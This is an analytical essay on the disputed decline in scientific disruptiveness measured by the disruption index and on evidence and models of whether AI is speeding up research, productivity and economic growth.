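*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) applied the index to about 45 million papers from 1945–2010 and 3.9 million US patents from 1976–2010. Average scores fell by around 90%, to nearly zero, according to *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026). The result made headlines around the world and came up in Congressional hearings. A 90% fall in the average doesn't mean that breakthroughs became 90% rarer, because the average combines positive and negative scores and most papers score close to zero.

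### Papers with no recorded references

The index gives odd results when a database lists no references for a paper, because B and R are then zero and a single citation is enough for a perfect score. If the database listed no references for the paper in the example, all eight papers that cite it would count toward F, and its score would rise from 0.4 to 1.

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1 in the data behind the 2023 result. A bug in the charting software had hidden them from the published histograms, but the averages included them. The papers scoring 1 make up 4.3% of all papers in the data and add 0.043 to the average paper's score. Park and colleagues reported an average of 0.040, so the other 96% must average about zero. When Holst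 and colleagues removed the scores of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

Most of these scores look like errors. Holst and colleagues randomly sampled 100 papers and 100 patents that had a perfect score and no recorded references, then checked the originals. They found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. This error is more common in older records, so the falling average may partly reflect improvements in the databases.

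However, the 100 papers came from SciSciNet, a free database, because the one used in 2023, Web of Science, is not openly available. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, a reply by Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), reports that 48 of the 100 were in Web of Science, which had the references for 45 of them. They also found that a fifth of the SciSciNet works they could classify were not research. The sample included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the Captain Underpants children's books. The hand check is therefore weak evidence about errors in Web of Science, but stronger evidence about patents, for which both groups used the same database.

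Park and colleagues also point out that some important papers really do cite nothing, such as Dennis Gabor's paper on holography, so removing every paper without references would discard some breakthroughs.

Both groups then used the same statistical model, which adjusts for fields, the number of references and works with no recorded references. The table shows how far the average score fell.

| Group and data | Period | Fall without adjusting for missing references | Fall after adjusting |
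|---|---|---|---|
| Holst and colleagues, papers in SciSciNet | 1945–2011 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Park and colleagues, papers in Web of Science | 1945–2010 | – | 0.08 |
| Holst and colleagues, patents | 1980–2010 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Park and colleagues, patents | 1980–2010 | – | 0.16 |

Holst and colleagues' figures still show a decline, about a fifth as large as the original for papers and two-fifths as large for patents. Park and colleagues are right that the critics passed over this, but they give too much weight to its statistical significance, because with more than 20 million papers even a trivial change would be significant.

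They also argue that the decline is large. A fall of 0.08 is nearly as big as the gap between the average paper and the average Nobel-winning one, which scores 0.131, and a rise of that size would lift a typical paper above 93% of all others. These comparisons are less impressive than they sound, because most scores are close to zero and a small change moves a paper past many others. Bad records can also easily distort the measure, since a paper with a missing reference list scores 1, far above the Nobel-winning average.

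A test with random citations didn't settle the matter either. In this test, a computer shuffles the citations but keeps the number that each paper gives and receives, so papers with no recorded references still have none. Holst and colleagues found that the average score fell almost as much in the shuffled data as in the real data, which suggests that the decline has little to do with what researchers chose to cite. Park and colleagues replied that shuffling also largely preserves R. When they left R out of the formula, the real scores fell and the shuffled ones stayed flat. But shuffling removes nearly every case in which a later paper cites both a paper and its source. B is then almost zero, so without R the shuffled score is close to 1 in every year, whatever caused the real decline.

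*Nature* published the critique and a reply on 12 August 2026, three years after the critics first submitted it. By then Holst and colleagues had softened their title to "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption". VUB, the Brussels university where most of them work, still says that almost the entire decline disappears, but adds that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking. In October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was not yet fully resolved. The original 90% figure is no longer reliable, though some decline in the index probably remains.

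### Longer reference lists

Even with perfect records, scores would tend to fall because researchers cite more than they used to. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. The more sources a paper cites, the more later papers cite at least one of them, which raises R. If R in the example rose from 2 to 12, the score would drop from 4/10 (0.4) to 4/20 (0.2), even though just as many later papers would cite the paper without its sources.

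In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) call this citation inflation. To test its effect, they compared ordinary articles in the journal *PNAS* with longer online articles from the same journal, which had longer reference lists but were otherwise very similar. They then analyzed 7.8 million papers from 1995–2015, adjusting for reference lists and data quality, and found a trend "at the level of noise", with disruptiveness rising slightly between 2005 and 2015.

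This result is good evidence about those two decades but not about the whole period since 1945, because the steepest measured decline came before 1990. Petersen and colleagues also left out papers with fewer than ten references or more than 1,000 citations, which may have removed some of the most disruptive work.

Citation inflation also casts doubt on the decline that remains in the table. Both groups use a model that assumes each extra reference lowers the score by the same amount. But R is in the formula's denominator, so the effect is not linear, and the model may not remove all of it.

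The patent data are also missing many references from early patents, because the database starts in the 1970s and those references are to patents from before then. Early patents therefore appear to cite less than they really did. Adjusting for patents with no recorded references doesn't correct for patents missing only some of theirs. Petersen and colleagues report that the decline became much smaller when Macher and colleagues restored the missing references.

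### A hundred other studies

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies with evidence on the trend, and a large majority report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are three of the paper's five authors. They chose which studies to include and how to describe them, and they sometimes use their comments on critical studies to continue the dispute. Still, readers can check the list because it gives each study's data and findings.

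The studies provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. At least 27 of them use either Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of papers, or SciSciNet, which derives from it. Missing references in the older records could affect all of these studies. Most of the studies also use some version of the disruption index, so longer reference lists could lower scores in many of them.

Studies that do not use citations are more valuable here. Bowen and colleagues analyzed the wording of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Bessen and colleagues found that challengers displace established companies less often than before, but weaker competition could cause that even if invention had not changed. Other researchers scored 4,114 car models and 12,554 mobile products by their similarity to earlier and later ones,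 and found that early models tended to be the most disruptive. This pattern would be expected as any product matures, so it is weak evidence about whether inventors are starting fewer new kinds of product.

The inventory also includes studies of Brazilian dance music and Japanese woodblock prints. Disruptiveness declined across all 11,000 prints but stayed stable within schools of artists. These studies make it less likely that bad citation records explain the whole decline, but they are weak evidence about the pace of technology.

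The exceptions are mostly in young or fast-changing fields. Disruptiveness rose in fetal surgery, in AI research after 2014, and in economics papers related to machine learning after 2010. Highly disruptive patents recovered after 2008, especially in information technology. Wu and colleagues argue that a fault in the index alone would not produce such a sensible pattern. This is a fair argument that the index measures something. But the evidence is mixed even within AI. Cao and Cai found that, in data ending in 2020, AI patents had become less disruptive over two decades in nearly every category.

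### A smaller share of a larger literature

A fall in papers' average disruptiveness, or in the share that are disruptive, doesn't necessarily mean fewer breakthroughs, because the number of papers has grown so much. In a 2025 study described in Wu and colleagues' inventory, Li and colleagues scored 41 million papers for disruptiveness. The share with a score above zero fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed stable.

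If the share of disruptive papers falls from 50% to 20%, their number still rises if the literature grows more than 2.5-fold. Over 55 years, that requires growth of about 1.7% a year, and the literature has grown much faster. If it grew tenfold, for example, 500 disruptive papers out of 1,000 would become 2,000 out of 10,000. The number of papers scoring above zero could therefore rise while the number of highly disruptive ones stayed the same.

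Park and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that the number of highly disruptive works was stable. Their critics and supporters often overlook this finding, although it matters more for the pace of discovery than average disruptiveness does. Research has still become less efficient by this measure, because a much larger workforce produces about the same number of these papers each year.

A steady number of breakthroughs produces a steady growth rate if each one adds a constant percentage, but a falling growth rate if each adds a constant amount. Counting papers can't show which is the case.

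### Asking scientists, and measuring results

For a 2018 article in *The Atlantic*, Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own field and choose the more important one in each pair. Physicists rated discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s, when quantum mechanics emerged, above those of later decades. In chemistry and medicine, later discoveries did slightly better than earlier ones. Collison and Nielsen concluded that science had at best held steady while the number of scientists and the money spent on them had grown enormously.

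The survey avoids the problems of citation data but has others. Nobel committees give about the same number of prizes every year, so the comparison covers only the very best discoveries and would miss an increase in discoveries just below that level. Older discoveries have also had more time to prove important, and few prizes had gone to work done after 1990.

Tyler Cowen, whose 2011 book described a "great stagnation", later reviewed a wider range of measures with Ben Southwood, including productivity, crop yields and life expectancy, in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* (2019). They found that measures of progress per person were mostly slowing, while measures of total progress were usually doing well. One of their measures of total progress is world output, but much of its recent growth came from poorer countries catching up, so it is weak evidence that scientists are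 discovering more.

Cowen and Southwood also give a reason not to judge inventions by their novelty. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine of 1485 was very original but had almost no effect on society, whereas the heavy plow let farmers in northern Europe feed many more people.

### Speed and style

The disruption index describes how new work relates to old work, which reflects the style of research more than its speed. The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, in the top 1%. The 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017, in the bottom 6%, although it was plainly a major advance. Part of the gap comes from the number of works each paper cited, 6 for the DNA paper and 452 for the genome paper. The genome paper also built on decades of genetics that later researchers still needed.

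High scores can be just as misleading. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026), a blog post, describes research by Newig and colleagues on the social sciences, where a high score often reflects relabeled ideas, missing citations or groups of researchers who ignore each other's work.

*The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026), a study of 3 million scientists, found that those who keep moving into new fields have become rarer since 1900. These scientists produce more disruptive work but fewer papers. A shift toward specialists could therefore lower the average disruption score while increasing the amount of research, and technology could advance faster or slower as a result. Refinement can sustain progress for a long time, as it did with Moore's law, which continued for decades mostly through improvements to the same basic method.

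Evidence of an actual slowdown has to come from results. In *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, Ritter (2026) uses "slowing" to mean falling research productivity, a measure of efficiency. Ritter's figures also show a fall in speed, with growth in US output per person down from about 2.5% a year in 1948–73 to 1.4% since 2000. The disruption index might help explain that fall, but it can't show that the fall happened.

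Breaks with the past could still matter for long-run growth. If every method eventually reaches its limit, as Kurzweil and Modis both believe, progress depends on replacing old methods with new ones. The number and size of these breaks then matter, rather than their share of all papers. Their number has been stable since the 1960s, which is no sign that science is running out of new directions but doesn't support the idea that breakthroughs are arriving ever faster.

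## Has AI sped up research or productivity so far?

If AI has sped up any kind of research, the effect should appear first in AI research, because AI developers build the tools, use them more heavily than almost anyone else, and keep detailed records of how their models improve.

### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes in half of its attempts. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks by November 2026, and estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a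 year.

METR first estimated a doubling about every seven months for 2019 to early 2025. The drop in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 is acceleration in the strict sense, at least on this measure.

The time a task takes a person is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Difficulty therefore rises much less between three minutes and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and five hours, although both are tenfold increases in time. Outside the two-to-30-minute range, multiplying a task's length by the same factor adds roughly the same difficulty. The best models had already passed that range by March 2025, so it can't explain the fast doublings in time horizons since then.

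Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are uncertain too, but this affects the horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in these estimates and found that a single horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged. The trend would be wrong only if the errors differed between short and long tasks, for instance because METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder ones.

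The bigger problem is that real work is messier than the test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's data with figures on how agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) perform inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolation put the frontier time horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which works out at about 12 minutes. Comparing the same models reduces the ratio to 33. Naam also found that the internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

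Some of this gap comes from the 80% threshold. If more than a fifth of the tasks researchers hand to agents are impossible or badly described, no agent can reach 80%. But a gap this large is a good reason not to treat METR's horizons as the length of job one can safely give an agent.

### A break in pretraining loss

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, a stage called pretraining. The model gives a probability to each possible continuation, and the loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. If p were always 50%, the loss in natural logarithms would be 0.69. A lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that models' capabilities come mainly from this ability to predict text, and reports the losses of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code.

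In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Loss is a logarithm, so a steeper line means a higher proportional rate of improvement, and this is also acceleration in the strict sense.

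The sevenfold speedup is in pretraining loss, which leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. It therefore doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, so most of the progress in those years came from later training. This means that progress during the slow period used as the comparison for 2026 was slow only in pretraining.

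The break may also be a one-off. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, similarly described the model it finished around March. If so, averaging the whole period since GPT-3.5 makes more sense, and gives a fall of 0.04 to 0.05 a year. That is about twice the earlier rate and less than a third of the later one. More months of data would help test this, because the faster fall should not last if it came from a backlog of research.

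Broader measures give some support to this reading. The Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) describes a December research note by METR on why two indexes of overall capability show no matching break. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from longer answers. Anthropic has now released its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), so the comparison no longer depends on one company.

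### Research inside the AI companies

Better models aren't evidence that AI helped to build them, because companies also hired more people and bought more computing power. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on its own use of AI. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users. They are also expensive. Some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

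Doubling the success rate on one kind of task doesn't double the pace of research. *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, warned in September that overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of activity. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but The Rundown AI notes that researchers also had more computing power, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from agents.

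METR used internal data and interviews with staff to try to measure the overall effect at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and that AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

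Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores. Mowshowitz accepts that the scores of public models alone could be read as a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including unreleased models gives a speed-up of about 1.9 times. That estimate would be too high if the chart dated older models by their public release but newer ones by their first use inside the company, because the newer models would then seem to have arrived sooner after the older ones than they did.

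If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple formula:

pace of better algorithms = (researchers' labor)^0.5 × (computing power for experiments)^0.5

With computing power held fixed, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress requires four times as much labor, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, which AI researchers can't increase by working faster. Doubling the overall pace therefore requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast, which implies 4 to 9 times as much labor. Cotra raises this to about 10 times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

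The two numbers agree, but the first depends on the exponents. If labor's exponent were 0.75 and computing power's 0.25, the same increase in pace would need only about 2.5 to 4.3 times as much labor, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the speed-up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of it came from progress getting easier, as happened when reinforcement learning began to work well. A doubling of the pace at one leading company is plausible, and AI probably contributed a good deal to it, but the public evidence doesn't show how much.

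### Proofs that a computer can check

AI's most striking results outside AI research have been in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases always have smooth solutions. In October it released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Scott Aaronson (2026) discusses in *The Mathocalypse*. The result implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, such as dividing a network into parts, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as exactly solving some of the hardest problems in computing.

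On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's.

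These results are better evidence of a speed-up than most lists of milestones, because nobody chose the problems with hindsight. The Clay Mathematics Institute included the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem in its list of seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. Mathematicians solved one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture, in the next 25 years. AI then helped to solve two more within three months. This pace may not last, because AI could be working through a backlog of old problems that happen to suit it.

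Mathematics suits AI because checking a proof can be far easier than finding one. Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer confirm that each step follows from the ones before. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two Lean organizations endorsed the proof the next day. People don't have to read every line of the proof, but they still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

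A fast and reliable checker makes even a low success rate useful. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving some step on each independent attempt. In 5,000 attempts, it has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one proof, and the checker discards the failures automatically. Without the checker, a mathematician would have to read about 1,000 attempts for every correct one. Developers can also use the checker in reinforcement learning by rewarding the model for each proof that passes.

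The same reasoning explains why progress has been uneven elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI, found acceleration on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

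A correct proof can also be hard to learn from. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Mathematicians usually value a famous proof partly for its methods, which they can apply to other problems. Other AI models may be able to reuse the Lean code, but people will benefit less until someone works out the proof's main ideas.

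### Scientists' time and scientists' papers

*AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week. If they spent all that time on equally productive research, a 40-hour week would now produce what used to take about 47 hours, a gain of about 17%. That gain would be one-off unless the time saved kept increasing.

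People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took about 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterward believed it had made them about 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, so that slowdown result is out of date, but there is little reason to think people have become better at estimating.

About 41% of the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Research can speed up even as the backlog grows. Suppose a laboratory used to have 10 ideas a month and test 8, and with AI it has 20 and tests 10. It gets 25% more results, but its backlog grows by 10 ideas a month instead of 2. If testing had doubled along with ideas, the laboratory would get twice as many results as before.

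The number of papers has risen much faster than 25%. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), the preprint server arXiv reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", and from October it limited each submitter to two papers a month. Paper counts measure activity, and the earlier growth of the scientific literature did not bring a matching rise in highly disruptive work.

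*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) compared authors' output before and after their preprints began to show signs of AI writing. Output rose by 24% to 89%, depending on the field and the author's background. Complex writing used to be a sign of a better paper, but among papers written with AI it had become a sign of a worse one. Reviewers therefore have more papers to read and can no longer rely on polished prose to decide which ones deserve attention.

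AI may also draw scientists toward the same questions. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI research covered a roughly 5% narrower range of topics, probably because AI works best where there is already plenty of data. The narrowing is small, and many of the AI papers used older kinds of machine learning, so the study is weak evidence about what chatbots and agents will do. Productive scientists may also have been more likely to adopt AI, which would exaggerate the gain in papers.

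Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan went further in *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025). They argued that scientists already publish far more papers than they can absorb, so using AI to write more is like adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay. They also worried that scientists would rely on AI models without understanding them and build on results that later prove wrong. The highway comparison fits the arXiv figures well, but not this year's mathematics, where a computer did most of the checking. None of these studies shows that AI has slowed science as a whole, or measures whether useful discoveries now come sooner.

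### Output per hour

In the wider economy, any effect is smaller or harder to see. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That is well above the 1.1% average of the 2010s and slightly above the rate Brynjolfsson needs to win his bet with Gordon, but below the roughly 3% of the computer boom. It is also at the low end of the range for the past two years, whereas one would expect it to be at the high end if AI were already pushing growth up quickly.

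Output per hour can rise without any new technology, for example when orders pick up and companies work their staff and machines harder. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes figures that try to remove this effect. Frey reports that in these figures, labor productivity grew by only 0.2% over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. He contrasts this with 1.8% annualized growth in that quarter alone. The Bureau's 2.2% for 2025 as a whole is a better comparison because it also covers a year, and it makes the gap larger. Still, no one can directly observe how hard people work, so one year of adjusted figures is weak evidence that underlying growth has almost stopped.

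Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. In February 2026, he argued in the *Financial Times* that the gains from AI were becoming visible, and estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025. The Bureau's later figure was half a percentage point lower. Even 2.7% would not have shown that AI was the cause, since growth had already picked up before most companies used AI.

Carollo and colleagues give AI little credit so far, mainly because of that timing. They think the recent pickup probably reflects causes older than generative AI. They completed most of their analysis in June, so it isn't evidence against gains from models released since then. They also expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

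AI has had a clearer effect on investment. Carollo and colleagues describe a surge in spending on data centers and their chips, which has pushed up prices enough to raise overall inflation. Building data centers adds to output even before anyone uses them to work more efficiently. Because this investment gives workers more equipment, it can also raise output per hour without raising TFP.

At work, as in science, the gain depends partly on how easily people can check the results. Frey calls the time spent checking a "verification tax". If AI saves an hour of drafting and the draft takes 40 minutes to check, the net saving is 20 minutes. In a large study of customer support, where the work is fairly standardized, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average. Beginners gained much more, and the most experienced workers gained little.

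Even gains of that size would hardly affect national figures while people use AI so little. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If all workers did the same, and AI made them 14% more productive during those hours, a 40-hour week would produce as much as 40.2 hours did before. That is a gain of about 0.5%, or a little over 0.1 percentage points a year since ChatGPT's launch, which is far too small to distinguish from the usual fluctuations. If AI had doubled what people got done in those hours, the gain would be almost 4%, or nearly one percentage point a year, which would be much easier to detect.

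## Could AI make technological change as a whole accelerate?

Carollo and colleagues found that AI has had only a small effect on overall productivity so far, so the case that it will speed up technology as a whole rests on models and forecasts. AI would extend the existing trend if it only offset falling research productivity and kept growth near 2% a year. It would break the trend if it raised growth above any rate on record and kept it there. It would reverse the trend if it turned the slowdown since the 1970s into a speed-up, or a speed-up into a slowdown.

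The fastest growth on record differs by country. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, Tamay Besiroglu points out that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by 10% a year or more. But those countries were mostly adopting technology that others had invented. US output also grew by more than 15% a year in the early 1940s, when war orders put idle workers and factories to use. The fairest comparison is with sustained growth in the most advanced economies. US output per person grew by about 2.5% a year in 1948–73, and output per hour by roughly 3% during the computer boom. A return to those rates would reverse the slowdown that followed, but growth of 5% a year for a decade would be a break from the past growth of these economies.

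A speed-up could also be temporary. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) give the example of the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until the market was saturated. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones describe how AI could even slow or stop growth. If some steps of innovation still need human researchers, and AI makes it easier for rivals to take an innovator's customers, companies have less reason to pay for those researchers.

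### When AI does the research

Before the demographic transition, better technology supported more people, who then had more ideas. AI could restart this loop if better technology led to more AI systems doing research. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give this as one of three reasons to think that AI could raise the rate of economic growth about tenfold. The others are that the AI workforce could expand very quickly and that automating many jobs within a few years would produce a burst of extra output.

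A feedback loop doesn't have to produce acceleration. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier. It saved time for researchers everywhere, including the Xerox engineers designing the next copier. But the gain was so small that the loop died out almost immediately.

The Jones equation shows how strong the loop must be. If AI does all the research and research effort S rises in proportion to the level of technology A, so that S = cA, the equation becomes

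growth rate of A = α·c^λ·A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, growth is hyperbolic, speeding up as technology advances. If β is greater, growth slows down because the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster than the number of researchers.

For the US economy as a whole, β is much too large. With the values MacAskill and Moorhouse use, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, doubling both technology and research effort would cut the growth rate by about two-thirds. Growth would accelerate only if research effort rose more than ninefold each time technology doubled. Research effort may be able to rise that fast, because technology (A) is measured here by total factor productivity (TFP), which takes decades to double, while AI improves much faster.

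In computing, the condition is much easier to meet. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of β for chips was only 0.2, with λ at 1. For software, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates that doubling research effort has generally more than doubled performance or efficiency. They see a roughly even chance that automated AI research would keep speeding up without more hardware. Some of this may already be happening. Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is AI progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research.

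AI progress could accelerate for years while total factor productivity barely changed. Technological change as a whole would accelerate only if AI also sped up research in other fields, such as medicine, energy and materials.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that even the loop within AI would last. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas get harder to find, that slow steps hold up fast ones, and that hardware faces physical limits. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear improvement, as in chess programs and weather forecasts. The Jones equation already allows for the first problem, and chips improved about three-million-fold even as ideas got harder to find. Whether improvement looks linear depends on the units. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Each 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of winning by about ten,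 so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds. The relevant unit here is the amount of research a better model can do, which no one has measured over many doublings.

### When machines do the production

Automation can also speed up growth through production, because machines produce the output that pays for more machines. Aghion and colleagues illustrate this with a model by the economist Joseph Zeira. It uses the production formula used to measure TFP, Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a), except that a reflects the share of tasks that machines perform. If A grows at rate g, output per worker eventually grows at g/(1 − a). If g is 1%, output per worker eventually grows 1.5% a year when a is one-third, 3% when it is two-thirds and 10% when it is nine-tenths.

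This model predicts rising growth over two centuries of automation, but growth stayed roughly constant for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues explain the difference with Baumol's cost disease. As some goods get cheaper, spending shifts toward the goods that improve slowly. This shift can keep growth steady even when machines do nearly everything, and it can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research.

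If machines did everything, labor would no longer limit output. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes that people invest 20% of output and that 5% of capital wears out each year. A dollar of capital now produces about 40 cents of output a year, so with these assumptions capital grows by 0.2 × 40% − 5%, or 3% a year. If fully automated factories produced 80 cents per dollar of capital, capital would grow by 11% a year, and if they produced $1.60, it would grow by 27%. Continued improvement in machines would therefore keep raising the growth rate.

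MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how quickly such an economy could expand. If automated factories could build copies of themselves in two years and spent three-quarters of their capacity doing so, their number would double about every two and a half years. A robot that cost $100,000 and did the work of five people earning $50,000 each would pay for itself in less than six months. But that payback time holds only while robots are scarce, because competition among millions of them would lower the price of their work.

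### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years once it matches human researchers. They count a century of progress as the growth in TFP that 100 more years at the past pace would bring. Research effort has grown by about 4% a year, which in the Jones equation gives long-run TFP growth of

0.75 × 4%/2.4 = 1.25% a year

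Fitting a century of technological change into a decade requires raising annual growth tenfold, from 1.25% to 12.5%. Growth is proportional to S^0.75, where S is research effort, so an immediate tenfold increase in growth requires 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as much research effort.

That is enough only at the start, because ideas get harder to find ten times as quickly too. To keep growth at 12.5%, research effort must rise by

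2.4 × 12.5%/0.75 = 40% a year

Over ten years that is a further 29-fold increase, bringing the total to about 620 times the original effort. Without the initial jump, effort would have to double roughly every year to reach that total.

In their cautious scenario, research effort grows fivefold a year after AI catches up with human researchers, or ten-million-fold in a decade. (A later passage gives ten-billion-fold as the low end, which doesn't match.) TFP would then rise about 50-fold, which would take more than 300 years at the past rate. Ten million is so far above 620 that λ and β could be quite far off without changing the conclusion.

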